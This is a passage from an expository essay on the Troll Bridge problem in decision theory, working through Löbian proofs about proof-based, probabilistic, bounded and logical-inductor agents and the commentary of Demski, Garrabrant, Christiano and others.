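PA proves that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent, since X guarantees that a crossing ends in an explosion, and the troll causes an explosion only in that case. The converse is easy. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so the agent's first test succeeds and the agent crosses. PA therefore proves

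A() = cross ↔ □⊥

The agent that received the reversed chocolate offer satisfied the same equivalence without harm, but in the Troll Bridge problem the payoff for crossing depends entirely on whether PA is consistent.

This equivalence explains why the agent is certain of disaster. To evaluate crossing, the agent in effect adds "I cross" to what it knows and considers what follows. PA cannot refute "I cross", since it would then prove its own consistency, so the agent can suppose it without contradiction. But the supposition is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which guarantees the explosion. When we call the bridge safe, we are imagining that the agent crosses and PA is consistent, and PA rules out that case.

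In the five-and-ten problem, the agent that took the five-dollar bill could have noticed that something was wrong, because PA proved two different payoffs for taking the ten. In the Troll Bridge problem, checking the provable payoffs for contradictions would reveal none. If PA is consistent, it proves exactly one utility for crossing, −10, and does not prove that the agent stays.

Stronger axioms help the agent only while the troll checks a weaker theory. Suppose the agent reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the troll still checks PA. The agent can then prove from the world's code that crossing yields 10, so it crosses safely. But the troll is supposed to punish flaws in the agent's own logic, so it should check the stronger theory. That theory cannot prove its own consistency either, and the nine steps apply to it unchanged.

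### The order of the assumptions

The proof in *Troll Bridge* makes its two assumptions in the opposite order, first that the agent crosses and then that PA proves X. It derives the explosion, drops the second assumption, and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses.

A commenter named Stuart objects to this use of Löb's theorem. The theorem requires PA to prove □B → B outright. Under an assumption C, we have only C → (□B → B), from which we cannot in general infer C → B. For example, let C be the sentence □B → B. Then C → (□B → B) is trivially true, so the inference would give us (□B → B) → B for every sentence B. If B is ⊥, this reduces to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

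The objection is correct, but reversing the order of the assumptions answers it. The nine steps above discharge both assumptions and prove □X → X outright in PA before applying Löb's theorem. We can reverse the order because X is a conditional about crossing. "If the agent crosses, then if PA proves X, the bridge blows up" is logically equivalent to "if PA proves X, then if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", which is □X → X.

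Stuart mentions that the original inference would be valid if the box stood for provability in PA with C added as an axiom. The bridge case meets this condition. Let C be "the agent crosses" and B be "the utility is −10". Proving B from PA plus C is the same as proving C → B from PA alone, and C → B is X. So the original argument was sound in substance, although its wording relied on a principle that is false in general. Demski had used the safe order in an earlier reply to Stuart in the same discussion.

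### Does the agent have to trust its own logic?

In steps 3 to 6, PA's inconsistency follows from the agent's crossing. The proof is easy to misread as relying on the agent's confidence that PA is consistent, which PA cannot supply. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), an introduction for non-specialists, originally made this mistake. Its agent, a robot called Rob, assumed that its logic was consistent and concluded that crossing would blow up the bridge. A reader pointed out that Rob cannot use this assumption because it cannot prove it, and the author rewrote the passage so that the inconsistency follows from the crossing there too.

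The Troll Bridge proof derives "if X is provable, then X" from the two programs. Another reader of the same post argued that any theory as strong as PA that can verify "if P is provable, then P" must be inconsistent. This is true of a theory that can verify it for every sentence P, because by Löb's theorem the theory would then prove every sentence. But the Troll Bridge proof needs it only for X.

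We need the consistency of PA only when we reason about the agent from outside, to conclude that it doesn't cross. The agent cannot prove this in PA, so it proves that crossing would be a disaster without proving that it won't cross.

### The built-in chicken rule

The agent's program has no explicit chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen observed that trying the highest utility first has the same effect, because if the agent proved that it would not cross, it would cross.

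Step 5 depends on this behaviour. In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule protected the agent because the agent's response to a spurious proof would have made the proof's conclusion false. At the bridge, a spurious proof against crossing would still lead the agent to cross, but it would also mean that PA was inconsistent, so the troll would make the proof's prediction come true. PA therefore proves □X → X here, whereas it proved □S → ¬S in the five-and-ten problem.

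The agent gets 0 when it could have had 10. Benson-Tilsen's optimality theorem doesn't apply here because PA can't prove that crossing yields 10.

Removing the chicken rule does not get the agent to cross. An agent that tries −10 first for crossing and 0 first for staying still refuses, by the same argument that made an agent with a bad search order refuse the ten-dollar bill. That argument doesn't involve the troll, so the agent would also refuse to cross a bridge that was always safe.

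### The agent's default action

Stuart's other objection concerns the last line of the agent's program. If that line returned "cross" instead of "stay", the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and step 3 would fail. Stuart suspected that an argument so sensitive to one line of code showed more about the code than about counterfactual reasoning.

Demski replies that it would already be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, because its designers would have to know in advance which default was right. He adds that the troll could instead blow up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line, since crossing merely because the search found nothing is also a dumb reason to cross. Demski expected the proof to work for this variant but had not checked it in detail.

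A simpler answer for the agent above is that it never reaches its last line. Its fourth test always succeeds, because PA proves that staying yields 0. PA can also prove that this test succeeds, so changing the last line leaves every step of the proof intact. Stuart later proposed a more general agent that searches through all possible utilities from highest to lowest, and noted that its default was irrelevant. Demski went through the proof for that agent, and Stuart agreed that the proof held.

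The default does matter for a shorter program that only looks for a proof that crossing yields 10 and takes its default action if it finds none. If the default is "stay", the earlier argument still works. If the default is "cross", the agent crosses whether or not it finds a proof, and the original troll lets it pass, so it gets 10.

With Demski's modified troll, this last agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent and the first test succeeds. PA can prove that the agent crosses, so if the test succeeds, PA proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The agent fails the test and crosses by default, and the troll blows up the bridge.

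The modified troll makes the explosion provable for this agent, as Demski expected, but the example is weaker because PA's prediction is correct and concerns an action that the agent takes. With the original troll, the agent is certain of an explosion that would not happen to a traveller who simply walked across.

### The decision and the belief

Demski does not object to the agent's decision to avoid the bridge, which is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent can prove that wading yields 0, but it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, because the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of PA.

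*Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's belief about what would have happened on the bridge, and suggests that the agent ought to be uncertain about this. To see what such uncertainty would look like, suppose the explosion depends on some other sentence D, which PA could neither prove nor refute even with □⊥ as an extra axiom. (Such sentences exist by Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.) The agent then crosses only if PA proves that D is false. PA doesn't, so the agent doesn't cross, just as it doesn't with the troll. But this time PA proves neither "A() = cross → U() = 10" nor "A() = cross → U() = −10". The agent stays off the bridge because it has a guaranteed payoff for wading and none for crossing, and it draws no conclusion about what would have happened if it had crossed.

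With the troll, the agent makes the same choice, but it can prove that crossing leads to disaster. Together with the world's code, X implies "A() = cross → □⊥". This is true as a material implication, since the agent doesn't cross, but as an answer to "what would happen if I crossed?", it means that arithmetic would turn out to be inconsistent if the agent walked over a bridge. Demski objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent, although several commenters dispute that the belief is irrational. The belief makes no practical difference to an agent restricted to proofs, because it would have stayed anyway. But an agent that could otherwise have judged the risk small enough to take would miss the benefit of crossing.

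## Why does the size of the harm make no difference?

If crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 units of utility and the chance of an explosion is one in a trillion, a traveller should cross unless the explosion would do more than about ten trillion units of harm. The proof-based agent could not reason this way, because it acts only on certainties. An agent that maximises expected utility ought to be able to, since it can give a low probability to PA being inconsistent and take the risk.

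*Troll Bridge* includes a version of the problem for such an agent, and the agent still refuses to cross, whether the penalty for the explosion is a billion or a millionth. Demski considers this version more damaging. The proof-based agent made a defensible choice for a strange reason, whereas this agent seems to make a plain mistake.

### An agent that weighs risks

The agent has a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. P(cross) is short for the probability of the sentence "A() = cross", and E(U | cross) is the expected utility conditional on crossing.

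```
def A():                    # the agent
    if P(cross) == 0:                return cross
    if P(stay) == 0:                 return stay
    if E(U | cross) > E(U | stay):   return cross
    return stay
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities, so the agent never has to condition on an action of probability zero. The third line is ordinary evidential decision theory, and the last line means the agent stays if the two options tie.

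If the first line returned "stay", the agent would avoid every bridge, with or without a troll, even though that line would look less reckless. It would do so by the same Löbian argument by which an agent with a bad search order refused the ten-dollar bill.

The troll adapts to the new agent. Crossing because of the first line is a dumb reason to cross, since the agent has compared nothing and is only defying its own prediction. So the troll blows up the bridge in that case and no other:

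```
def U():                    # the world
    if A() == cross:
        if P(cross) == 0:   return -h    # the troll blows up the bridge
        else:               return 10
    else:
        return 0
```

The original problem has h = 10. Leaving h open lets us see what happens when the harm changes.

### Respecting logic

The argument's only assumption about P is that it gives probability one to whatever PA proves and zero to whatever PA refutes. No computer can calculate such a function exactly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all arithmetical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. The agent here is idealised as having already finished this refinement.

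If PA is consistent, the two halves of the definition imply each other. If PA were inconsistent, they would conflict, as Demski notes in the comments under *Troll Bridge*. PA would then prove and refute every sentence, so one half would set every probability to one and the other would set every probability to zero. The proof below uses the half that gives zero, so an inconsistent PA makes P(cross) zero, the agent's first line makes it cross, and the bridge blows up.

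The converse also holds if P gives zero *only* to sentences that PA refutes. Suppose P(cross) = 0. Then PA refutes "A() = cross". PA can prove that it refutes this sentence, so it can also prove that P(cross) = 0 and hence that the agent crosses. PA therefore both proves and refutes "A() = cross", which makes it inconsistent. For an agent of this kind, "P(cross) = 0" and "PA is inconsistent" are equivalent, so the new troll punishes the agent under the same condition as the old one.

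Let F be this fault and p the probability the agent gives it. Since PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, p is greater than zero. The agent therefore gives some small probability to the sentence "P(cross) = 0", even though P(cross) is positive. This is odd, but we should expect it from an agent that cannot be sure its own logic is sound.

### The proof

A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that uncertainty should block the argument. The proof-based agent crosses only if PA has proved something good about crossing, but an uncertain agent needs no such proof, since a 99% chance of getting 10 would be reason enough to cross. This is a fair objection to the earlier proof, and step 4 of the version for probabilities answers it.

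Let X be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −h", where h is positive.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Two lines of the agent's program return "cross". One applies if P(cross) is zero, and the other if crossing has the higher conditional expected utility.
4. The agent cannot have crossed by comparing expected utilities. It makes that comparison only if P(cross) and P(stay) are both positive. Since PA proves X, it refutes "the agent crosses and the utility is something other than −h", and P gives that sentence probability zero. All of P(cross) therefore lies on the explosion, and E(U | cross) = −h. The world's code fixes E(U | stay) at 0, which is higher.
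5. So the agent crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −h.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that, if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, given that it can verify how P works. So PA proves □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Step 1 supposes that PA refutes a safe crossing, and under that supposition an agent that respects logic cannot assign a safe crossing the reader's 99% probability. The supposition turns out to be true, so this restriction applies to the agent's actual beliefs. The expected utility of crossing is −h, and the agent stays and gets 0.

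### What an ordinary risk would look like

For comparison, take an agent that treats the fault as an ordinary hazard, with the same probability p whether or not it crosses. Its expected utility for crossing is

10(1 − p) − hp

and staying is worth 0. Crossing is better exactly when

p < 10 / (10 + h)

The table applies this formula to four sizes of harm. The third column shows the value of crossing for the risk-weighing agent if p is one in a trillion, and the fourth shows its value for the agent that respects logic.

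| Harm h | Risk-weighing agent crosses if p is below | Value of crossing, if p is one in a trillion | Value of crossing to the agent that respects logic | Choice of the agent that respects logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9999999 | just under 10 | −0.000001 | stay |
| 10 | 0.5 | just under 10 | −10 | stay |
| 1 million | about 1 in 100,000 | 9.999999 | −1 million | stay |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 100 million | 9.999 | −1 billion | stay |

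If the harm is a billion, anyone who puts the chance of a fault at one in a million is right to wade. But the agent that respects logic also wades in the top row, giving up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of one millionth. The agent that weighs risks would cross in that row even if it thought a fault was 99% likely.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes both the harm and its probability small. A safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion is worth -0.0001, and the prior probability that the bridge blows up if crossed is 0.0001. Treated as an ordinary risk, crossing is worth about 0.9999, yet the agent refuses to cross whatever its priors. However, an agent that respects logic can assign a probability of 0.0001 to the fault but not to an explosion conditional on crossing, because PA's proof of X fixes that conditional probability at one.

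### How a tiny risk becomes a certainty

The step from one number to the other is a single division. As with the proof-based agent, crossing and the fault are provably equivalent: crossing implies an explosion, which only the fault can cause, and the fault makes the agent cross by its first line. P must therefore give them the same probability:

P(cross) = P(F) = p

The probability of the fault, given that the agent crosses, is then

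P(F | cross) = P(F and cross) / P(cross) = p / p = 1

If p is one in a trillion, the fraction is one trillionth divided by one trillionth, which is one. Making PA's consistency more credible lowers the numerator and denominator equally, so the fraction stays at one.

By contrast, an agent considering the rickety bridge with a 1% chance of collapse can picture a hundred equally likely cases in which it crosses, and in ninety-nine of them it arrives. The chance of collapse stays at 1% when the agent supposes that it crosses, because the state of the planks is unrelated to its reasons for crossing. At the troll's bridge, the agent has no cases in which it crosses and arrives. It considers the bridge overwhelmingly likely to be safe, but in every case where the bridge is safe, the agent stays on the bank.

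Since p is positive, P(cross) is positive, so the conditional expectation is well defined. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that adding uncertainty can make counterfactuals well defined without making them reasonable. The agent bases its estimate of crossing entirely on the one-in-a-trillion scenario in which its logic is broken, which is unrepresentative of the bridge in front of it.

### The beliefs of an agent that crosses

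The agent's pessimism is at least self-consistent. It expects crossing to go badly, so it stays, and it correctly predicts that it will stay. But optimism would be self-consistent as well. Let q stand for one in a trillion, and compare two sets of beliefs about the same bridge:

| Scenario | Beliefs of an agent that stays | Beliefs of an agent that crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses, no fault | 0 | 1 − 2q |
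| Crosses because of the fault | q | q |
| Stays | 1 − q | q |

Both columns add up to one, and both give the fault the same probability. In the right-hand column, the probability of the fault given crossing is q / (1 − q), still about one in a trillion. With h = 10, crossing has an expected utility of almost exactly 10, so the third line of the program returns "cross". The agent crosses and gets 10, as it expected to. (It has to keep a little probability on staying, because an agent that was certain of crossing would stay by its second line.)

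The two agents predict about equally well. Each gives nearly all its probability to the action it actually takes and the outcome that actually follows. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent's conditional expectations could consistently favour crossing if something blocked the Löbian proof.

Nothing blocks the argument for an agent that respects logic. The top cell of the right-hand column gives a high probability to "the agent crosses and the utility is 10", but PA proves X, which contradicts that statement, so the cell has to be zero. FairBot's case was similar, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both looked coherent until Löb's theorem showed that the result is cooperation, whereas at the bridge the theorem implies the worse of the two outcomes.

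The proof also works for every P that meets the assumptions, because it does not depend on how P distributes probability among sentences that PA leaves open. The agent's designers therefore cannot avoid this result by choosing a more optimistic prior (a different set of starting probabilities). The top cell would still be zero if they gave PA's consistency any probability below one.

### Where the argument stops

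The proof uses the size of the harm, h, only in step 4, to compare −h with 0. That step works exactly when an explosion is no better than staying. This includes the case h = 0, where the two are equally good, because this agent stays on a tie.

The argument fails if an explosion is even slightly better than staying. If it is worth +0.000001, both possible results of crossing beat staying, so the third line returns "cross" whatever probabilities the agent gives them. The agent does reach the third line, because a sound PA never triggers the chicken rule. It then crosses and collects 10, because the fault is absent.

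Raising the value of the explosion from 0 to one millionth therefore raises the agent's actual payoff from 0 to 10, although there is no explosion in either case. Such a small change in value would hardly affect an agent that weighed the risk.

The size of the reward for crossing safely makes no difference either. If it were a billion instead of 10, every step of the proof would still hold, because the agent multiplies the reward by a probability of zero. In the comments under *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that an agent should find the risk worth taking for some choice of utilities that keeps the three outcomes in the same order, with a safe crossing best and an explosion worst. This agent fails that standard because no such choice makes it cross.

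The rule for ties makes little difference. For an agent that crosses on a tie, Demski has the troll also punish crossing on a tie, and the proof works in the same way. But if h is greater than zero, the original troll is enough. Supposing that PA proves X, crossing is worth −h and staying is worth 0, so no tie can arise.

### Caution and pessimism

One commenter under *Troll Bridge* attributes the agent's refusal to cross to excessive caution, saying that it optimises for the worst case. Under this rule, usually called maximin, an agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Demski replies that the agent can refuse even if being blown up is only slightly worse than not crossing. That is true, but it does not distinguish the agent from one following maximin, which would also refuse if being blown up were worse by only a millionth.

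Maximin and expected-utility agents do behave differently at a rickety bridge with no troll. The maximin agent considers only the possible collapse and doesn't cross, whereas the expected-utility agent crosses. The expected-utility agent's decision rule handles ordinary danger properly.

We can also keep the beliefs and replace the decision rule in the third line with the most reckless one available, which compares actions only by their best outcome with positive probability. If PA proves X, −h is the only outcome of crossing with positive probability, so the agent crosses only by its first line. The proof then works as before, and this agent also refuses to cross.

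For a related reason, risk aversion cannot explain why the agent refuses to cross. A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff, so it demands better odds. If it counts every loss a hundredfold, for instance, its threshold at h = 10 falls from a one-half chance of loss to about 1%. It would still cross if the chance were one in a trillion. The agent that respects logic treats crossing as a guaranteed loss, which even a risk-seeking agent would decline.

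The case would be different if the agent refused to cross because it thought PA was probably inconsistent. With h = 10, any probability of inconsistency above one half would justify staying. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls such a refusal reasonable, and its first test of a real Troll Bridge is that the refusal doesn't depend on the agent's starting beliefs.

A typical reinforcement-learning agent fails this test. It learns from experience which actions bring high rewards, sometimes acts at random, and does no logical reasoning. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. If the agent starts pessimistic about crossing, it crosses only as an experiment, so every attempt ends in an explosion and it may never learn to cross. If it starts optimistic, it crosses because it expects to gain, receives its reward of 10, and keeps crossing.

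Agents that predict their own behaviour can also be trapped by their starting beliefs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that forecast their own actions along with their observations and choose evidentially, as the agent at the bridge does. They define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a state in which each agent's behaviour is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent convinced that any change of routine would earn it nothing could keep to its routine forever and never meet evidence against that conviction. But the conviction comes from the agent's prior, and with a different prior it would try something new. To change the agent's behaviour at the troll's bridge, the designers would have to give it a P that ignores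 a proof.

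## Do uncertainty, learning and experiment remove the problem?

The agent that refuses to cross whatever the odds is an idealisation, because its probabilities already account for every theorem of PA. A real reasoner has found only some proofs, and until it finds the Löbian proof, a 99% chance of crossing safely still seems a good reason to cross. According to a comment under *Troll Bridge*, a reasoner who survived the crossing would also have some outside evidence that its logic was sound.

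Demski replied that an uncertain reasoner must still accept a proof. The 99% was a provisional estimate for a question the reasoner hadn't settled. If it then finds a proof that crossing ends in an explosion, it has to move to 100%. On this view, the ideal agent and the real one differ only in when they find the proof.

This assumes that there is a proof to find. The earlier proofs used Löb's theorem, which requires □X → X, where X is "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The reader who first raised the 99% odds later asked what □ means for an agent with limited time. If □X means that PA proves X, the implication is doubtful, because the agent may not have found the proof and may keep crossing at 99%. The implication seems to hold if □X means that the agent's own search finds a proof of X, but a limited search yields only finitely many theorems, and the usual form of Löb's theorem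 doesn't apply to such a weak system. Demski thought that a limited prover could still use a version of the theorem, given some extra assumptions.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves such a version. It uses PA with two conveniences, binary numerals and abbreviations, and measures a proof by the number of characters it takes to write out. Instead of one sentence, it deals with a family of sentences X(k), one for each limit k. In its simplest form:

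**Suppose PA proves, for every k, "if X(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then X(k) is true". Then there is a number K such that PA proves X(k) for every k above K.**

In the general form, the limit is a function f(k), and how fast it has to grow depends on how many characters PA needs to confirm that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow the logarithm of k. The logarithm reflects the length of k when written out. One general proof covers all large k, and adapting it to a particular k takes little more than writing that number, which has only 20 binary digits for a limit of a million characters.

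This theorem implies that two copies of FairBot still cooperate if the limit on their proof searches is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such copies would do, and all of them either expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

We can apply the theorem to an agent at the bridge that checks every proof of up to k characters. The agent values staying at 0. It values crossing at −10 if it finds a proof that crossing ends in an explosion, and otherwise uses its rough estimates, which favour crossing. It also has a chicken rule with the same limit, so it crosses if it finds a proof that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Let X(k) be "if the agent with limit k crosses, the bridge blows up".

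1. Suppose the agent's search finds a proof of X(k), and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. It valued crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it didn't cross because of its estimates. It crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so X(k) is true.
4. This holds for every k, and PA can verify it. By Critch's theorem, PA proves X(k) for every k above some K.
5. The proof for a particular k is only about log k characters longer than a fixed general proof. If k is large enough, the agent finds it and stays.

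So a limit on the agent's search can postpone the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent with a small k never finds the proof, keeps its 99%, and crosses safely. The weaker reasoner therefore does better, which is odd but not contradictory. The theorem doesn't specify how large K is.

It also covers only agents that defer to every proof they find, and it may not extend to agents that act on high probability. A comment under *Musings on Exploration* reports that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "provable" with "at least 95% probable". One obstacle is that proofs of X and of X → Y combine into a proof of Y, but if X and X → Y each have probability 95%, the guaranteed probability of Y is only 90%.

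### Beliefs as market prices

To go further, we need a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't settled. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that fact follows from logic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement can't be more probable than anything it implies, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

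A logical inductor treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems day by day while traders buy and sell shares, each following a strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

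Under this condition, the prices can't contain a lasting pattern of errors that an efficient program could spot, because some trader would exploit it forever. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is too large for it to compute the digit. Its prices also become logically consistent in the limit. But most of these guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long it takes. A logical inductor also isn't a decision procedure, so we have to add one to get an agent. The obvious choice is to take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, at current prices. This is evidential decision theory with a market in place of the probability function P.

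### Bets that nobody ever settles

Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that this agent may never settle on the ten-dollar bill, even if it faces the five-and-ten problem every day.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it stakes everything on two conditional bets: if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets, say, 0. No other trader has enough money to move the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's first bet was accurate, and its second is void because a conditional bet lapses when its condition fails. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

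Here the agent never takes the 10 because it holds a false belief about the 10 that only taking it could correct. The result resembles a spurious proof, but it involves no proof and depends on how wealth happened to be distributed in the market at the start. With a different starting distribution, the agent would take the 10.

Having the market give every action some minimum probability, which one reader asked about, would not be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10. Another reply made the fair point that an inductor would get this particular problem right if it gave probability one to whatever had been proved, since "taking the 10 yields 10" has such a short proof. But the example stands in for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory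 of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give the same obstacle as their reason for not basing a theory of choice on a logical inductor's expected utilities.

### Trying every action now and then

The usual remedy is exploration, where the agent picks an action at random with some small probability ε. The wealthy trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the 10, and Garrabrant reports that the exploring agent learns to take the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. Each day's agent is a somewhat larger program than the last, so it in effect learns from the experiments of simpler versions of itself.

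*Troll Bridge* gets from the chicken rule to exploration in two small steps. First, the agent takes any action to which it assigns a probability below ε, not just zero. Second, the agent takes the action at random with probability ε, whatever it believes.

The chicken rule and exploration are both ways to give an agent a usable answer to "what happens if I do this?" The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take an action it still has to reason about. Exploration ensures that the agent's experience includes examples of the action.

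Estimating the outcome of an action with very small probability isn't much better than estimating it for an action with probability zero. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem that the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition gets less likely, because calculating the estimate means dividing by the condition's probability. An error of 0.001 before the division becomes 0.1 for an action with probability 1%, and 1 for an action with probability 0.1%.

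Exploration has an obvious cost. The same post points out that an agent that explores forever will sooner or later try launching a nuclear arsenal, or flying downward when it is already near the ground. (An agent could instead experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, which is a different rule.)

Garrabrant considers another fault more serious. An exploring agent can take the same action by choice or by chance, and the results can differ. Suppose the agent gets a modest reward for taking the 10, and a much larger one if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the 5. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes on an exploring day. The agent learns from those days that the 10 always pays a little more. It settles on the 10, the predictor comes to expect this, and the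 agent loses the larger reward.

### The troll that punishes exploration

Crossing the bridge because a random number came up is crossing for a dumb reason, so the troll should blow up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Discussions of this version usually assign a utility of 1 to crossing safely, 0.5 to staying and 0 to an explosion.

Suppose the agent explores on 2% of days and on those days tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, so exploratory crossings happen on 1% of all days. If it stays on the other 98%, all its crossings end in an explosion, and it values crossing at 0. If it crosses on the other 98%, then 98 of every 99 crossings succeed, and it values crossing at about 0.99. Staying is worth 0.5, so in both cases the agent's estimates favor what it already does.

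The Löbian proof removes this symmetry. *Troll Bridge* gives the proof for an exploring agent whose beliefs respect logic. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. If PA proves that crossing on a certain day ends in an explosion, the agent can cross that day only because it is exploring or because PA is inconsistent, so the bridge does blow up. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and the agent stops choosing to cross, no matter how many times it has crossed safely.

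According to the post, the same thing eventually happens to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross for a long time, collect its reward, and appear to have learned that the bridge is safe. Then the theorem prover outputs the Löbian proof, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

The post omits the proof for this case because it is more complicated. Demski had sketched an argument for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), but warned that the details were unchecked. That agent uses an early, less informed state of the market to choose a policy for using the later, better informed prices. The early market eventually finds the troublesome proof too, because it also gets more time from one round to the next, although its time grows more slowly.

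The sketch relies on the claim that, in sufficiently late rounds, the market's prices nearly agree with whatever is provable. If crossing is provably bad, the agent then can't go on valuing it highly. Commenting on the sketch, Paul Christiano didn't believe the argument. He thought that both the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and he proposed testing the argument by asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth tried hard to get the agent to cross.

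Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a sentence has a proof, this trader is eliminated immediately. If prices move quickly but not instantly towards what is proved, Demski expected much the same result, but could see how the difference might block the proof.

### How fast a proof moves the market

Christiano's test case is a good one because the answer depends on the design of the market. The Löbian argument works only if the agent acts on X whenever X has a proof. A market where the price of X jumps to 100% once X is proved meets this condition by design, and an agent that uses it probably refuses to cross.

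The standard logical inductor has no such jump, but a proof of X still makes the agent believe X, even if a rich trader favours crossing. Each trader has a budget, and the market scales down any trade that could lose more than that budget in some world consistent with the theorems so far. Once X is a theorem, a share in X is worth $1 in all of those worlds, so buying it for less can't lose money and the budget no longer limits the purchase. A trader with almost no money can then order any number of shares it can name, enough to outweigh the rich trader. The standard inductor may therefore also end up refusing to cross.

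The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's five-and-ten example. Once "taking the 10 yields 10" has a proof, some tiny trader can overwhelm the rich one, and the agent takes the 10. But a spurious proof would let a tiny trader do the same if it came first, so the order in which the theorem prover publishes its results might determine which bill the agent takes.

### A market with capped trades

A modified market closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at a time, even when the trade is risk-free. A proof of X then shifts the price of X only gradually, and a rich trader can resist the shift.

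The agent's designers can use this to get it across the bridge. They add a trader, the enforcer, that buys shares in a safe crossing (conditional on crossing). It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents, and has spent all it is allowed to by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Staying is worth 0.5, or 50 cents, and the enforcer begins to trade only once the market's estimate for staying has settled close enough to that figure. From then on, the agent values crossing more than staying, and so crosses, for as long as the enforcer's money lasts.

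The other traders can break the enforcer only by selling it more shares than it can afford. But they get at most 51 cents for a share that pays $1 unless the agent was exploring. If 98 crossings in 99 succeed, as in the example above, the sellers pay out about 99 cents per share on average and lose about 48. The enforcer also has more money than they do. A run of explosions could still let them bankrupt it, but a larger starting stake makes this less likely. With a large enough stake, the probability that the agent crosses forever, exploration aside, should come as close to one as the designers like.

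The Löbian proof fails because PA cannot show that a proof of "crossing today ends in an explosion" would lead to the explosion, which Löb's theorem requires. If such a proof appeared, the price would hardly move at first, the enforcer would prop it up, and the agent would cross by choice. The troll would let it pass, so the proof's conclusion would be false.

The argument that the agent keeps crossing is incomplete. The standard result is that a gambler who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. The argument depends on the stronger claim that such a gambler will very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent, which is plausible but still a conjecture here. The argument also assumes that each day's payoff is completely uncertain until the market learns it.

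It also requires unbiased feedback. If news of explosions arrived promptly but news of safe crossings arrived late, the enforcer would pay for its losses before collecting its winnings, and it could go broke even though most crossings succeeded. This problem does not arise if each day's payoff is known immediately.

Strictly speaking, the capped market isn't a logical inductor. Prices lag behind proofs, and an efficient trader that places fast-growing bets on settled sentences can make unlimited profits from the gap. All the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors appear to hold for the capped market too, since the traders in those proofs don't need to make such bets.

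*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects to this kind of solution. An agent whose beliefs don't fully respect logic may block the Löbian proof by luck, but any gap between proofs and prices lets traders make a free profit. Every ordinary standard for good beliefs favours closing the gap, even though the agent would then decide much worse, and the theory of belief gives no reason to make an exception here. I think the objection is right about the capped market as a theory of rational belief, but the construction still answers Christiano's question by showing that learning from experience can overcome the proof if the market accepts it slowly enough.

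### Learners that don't follow proofs

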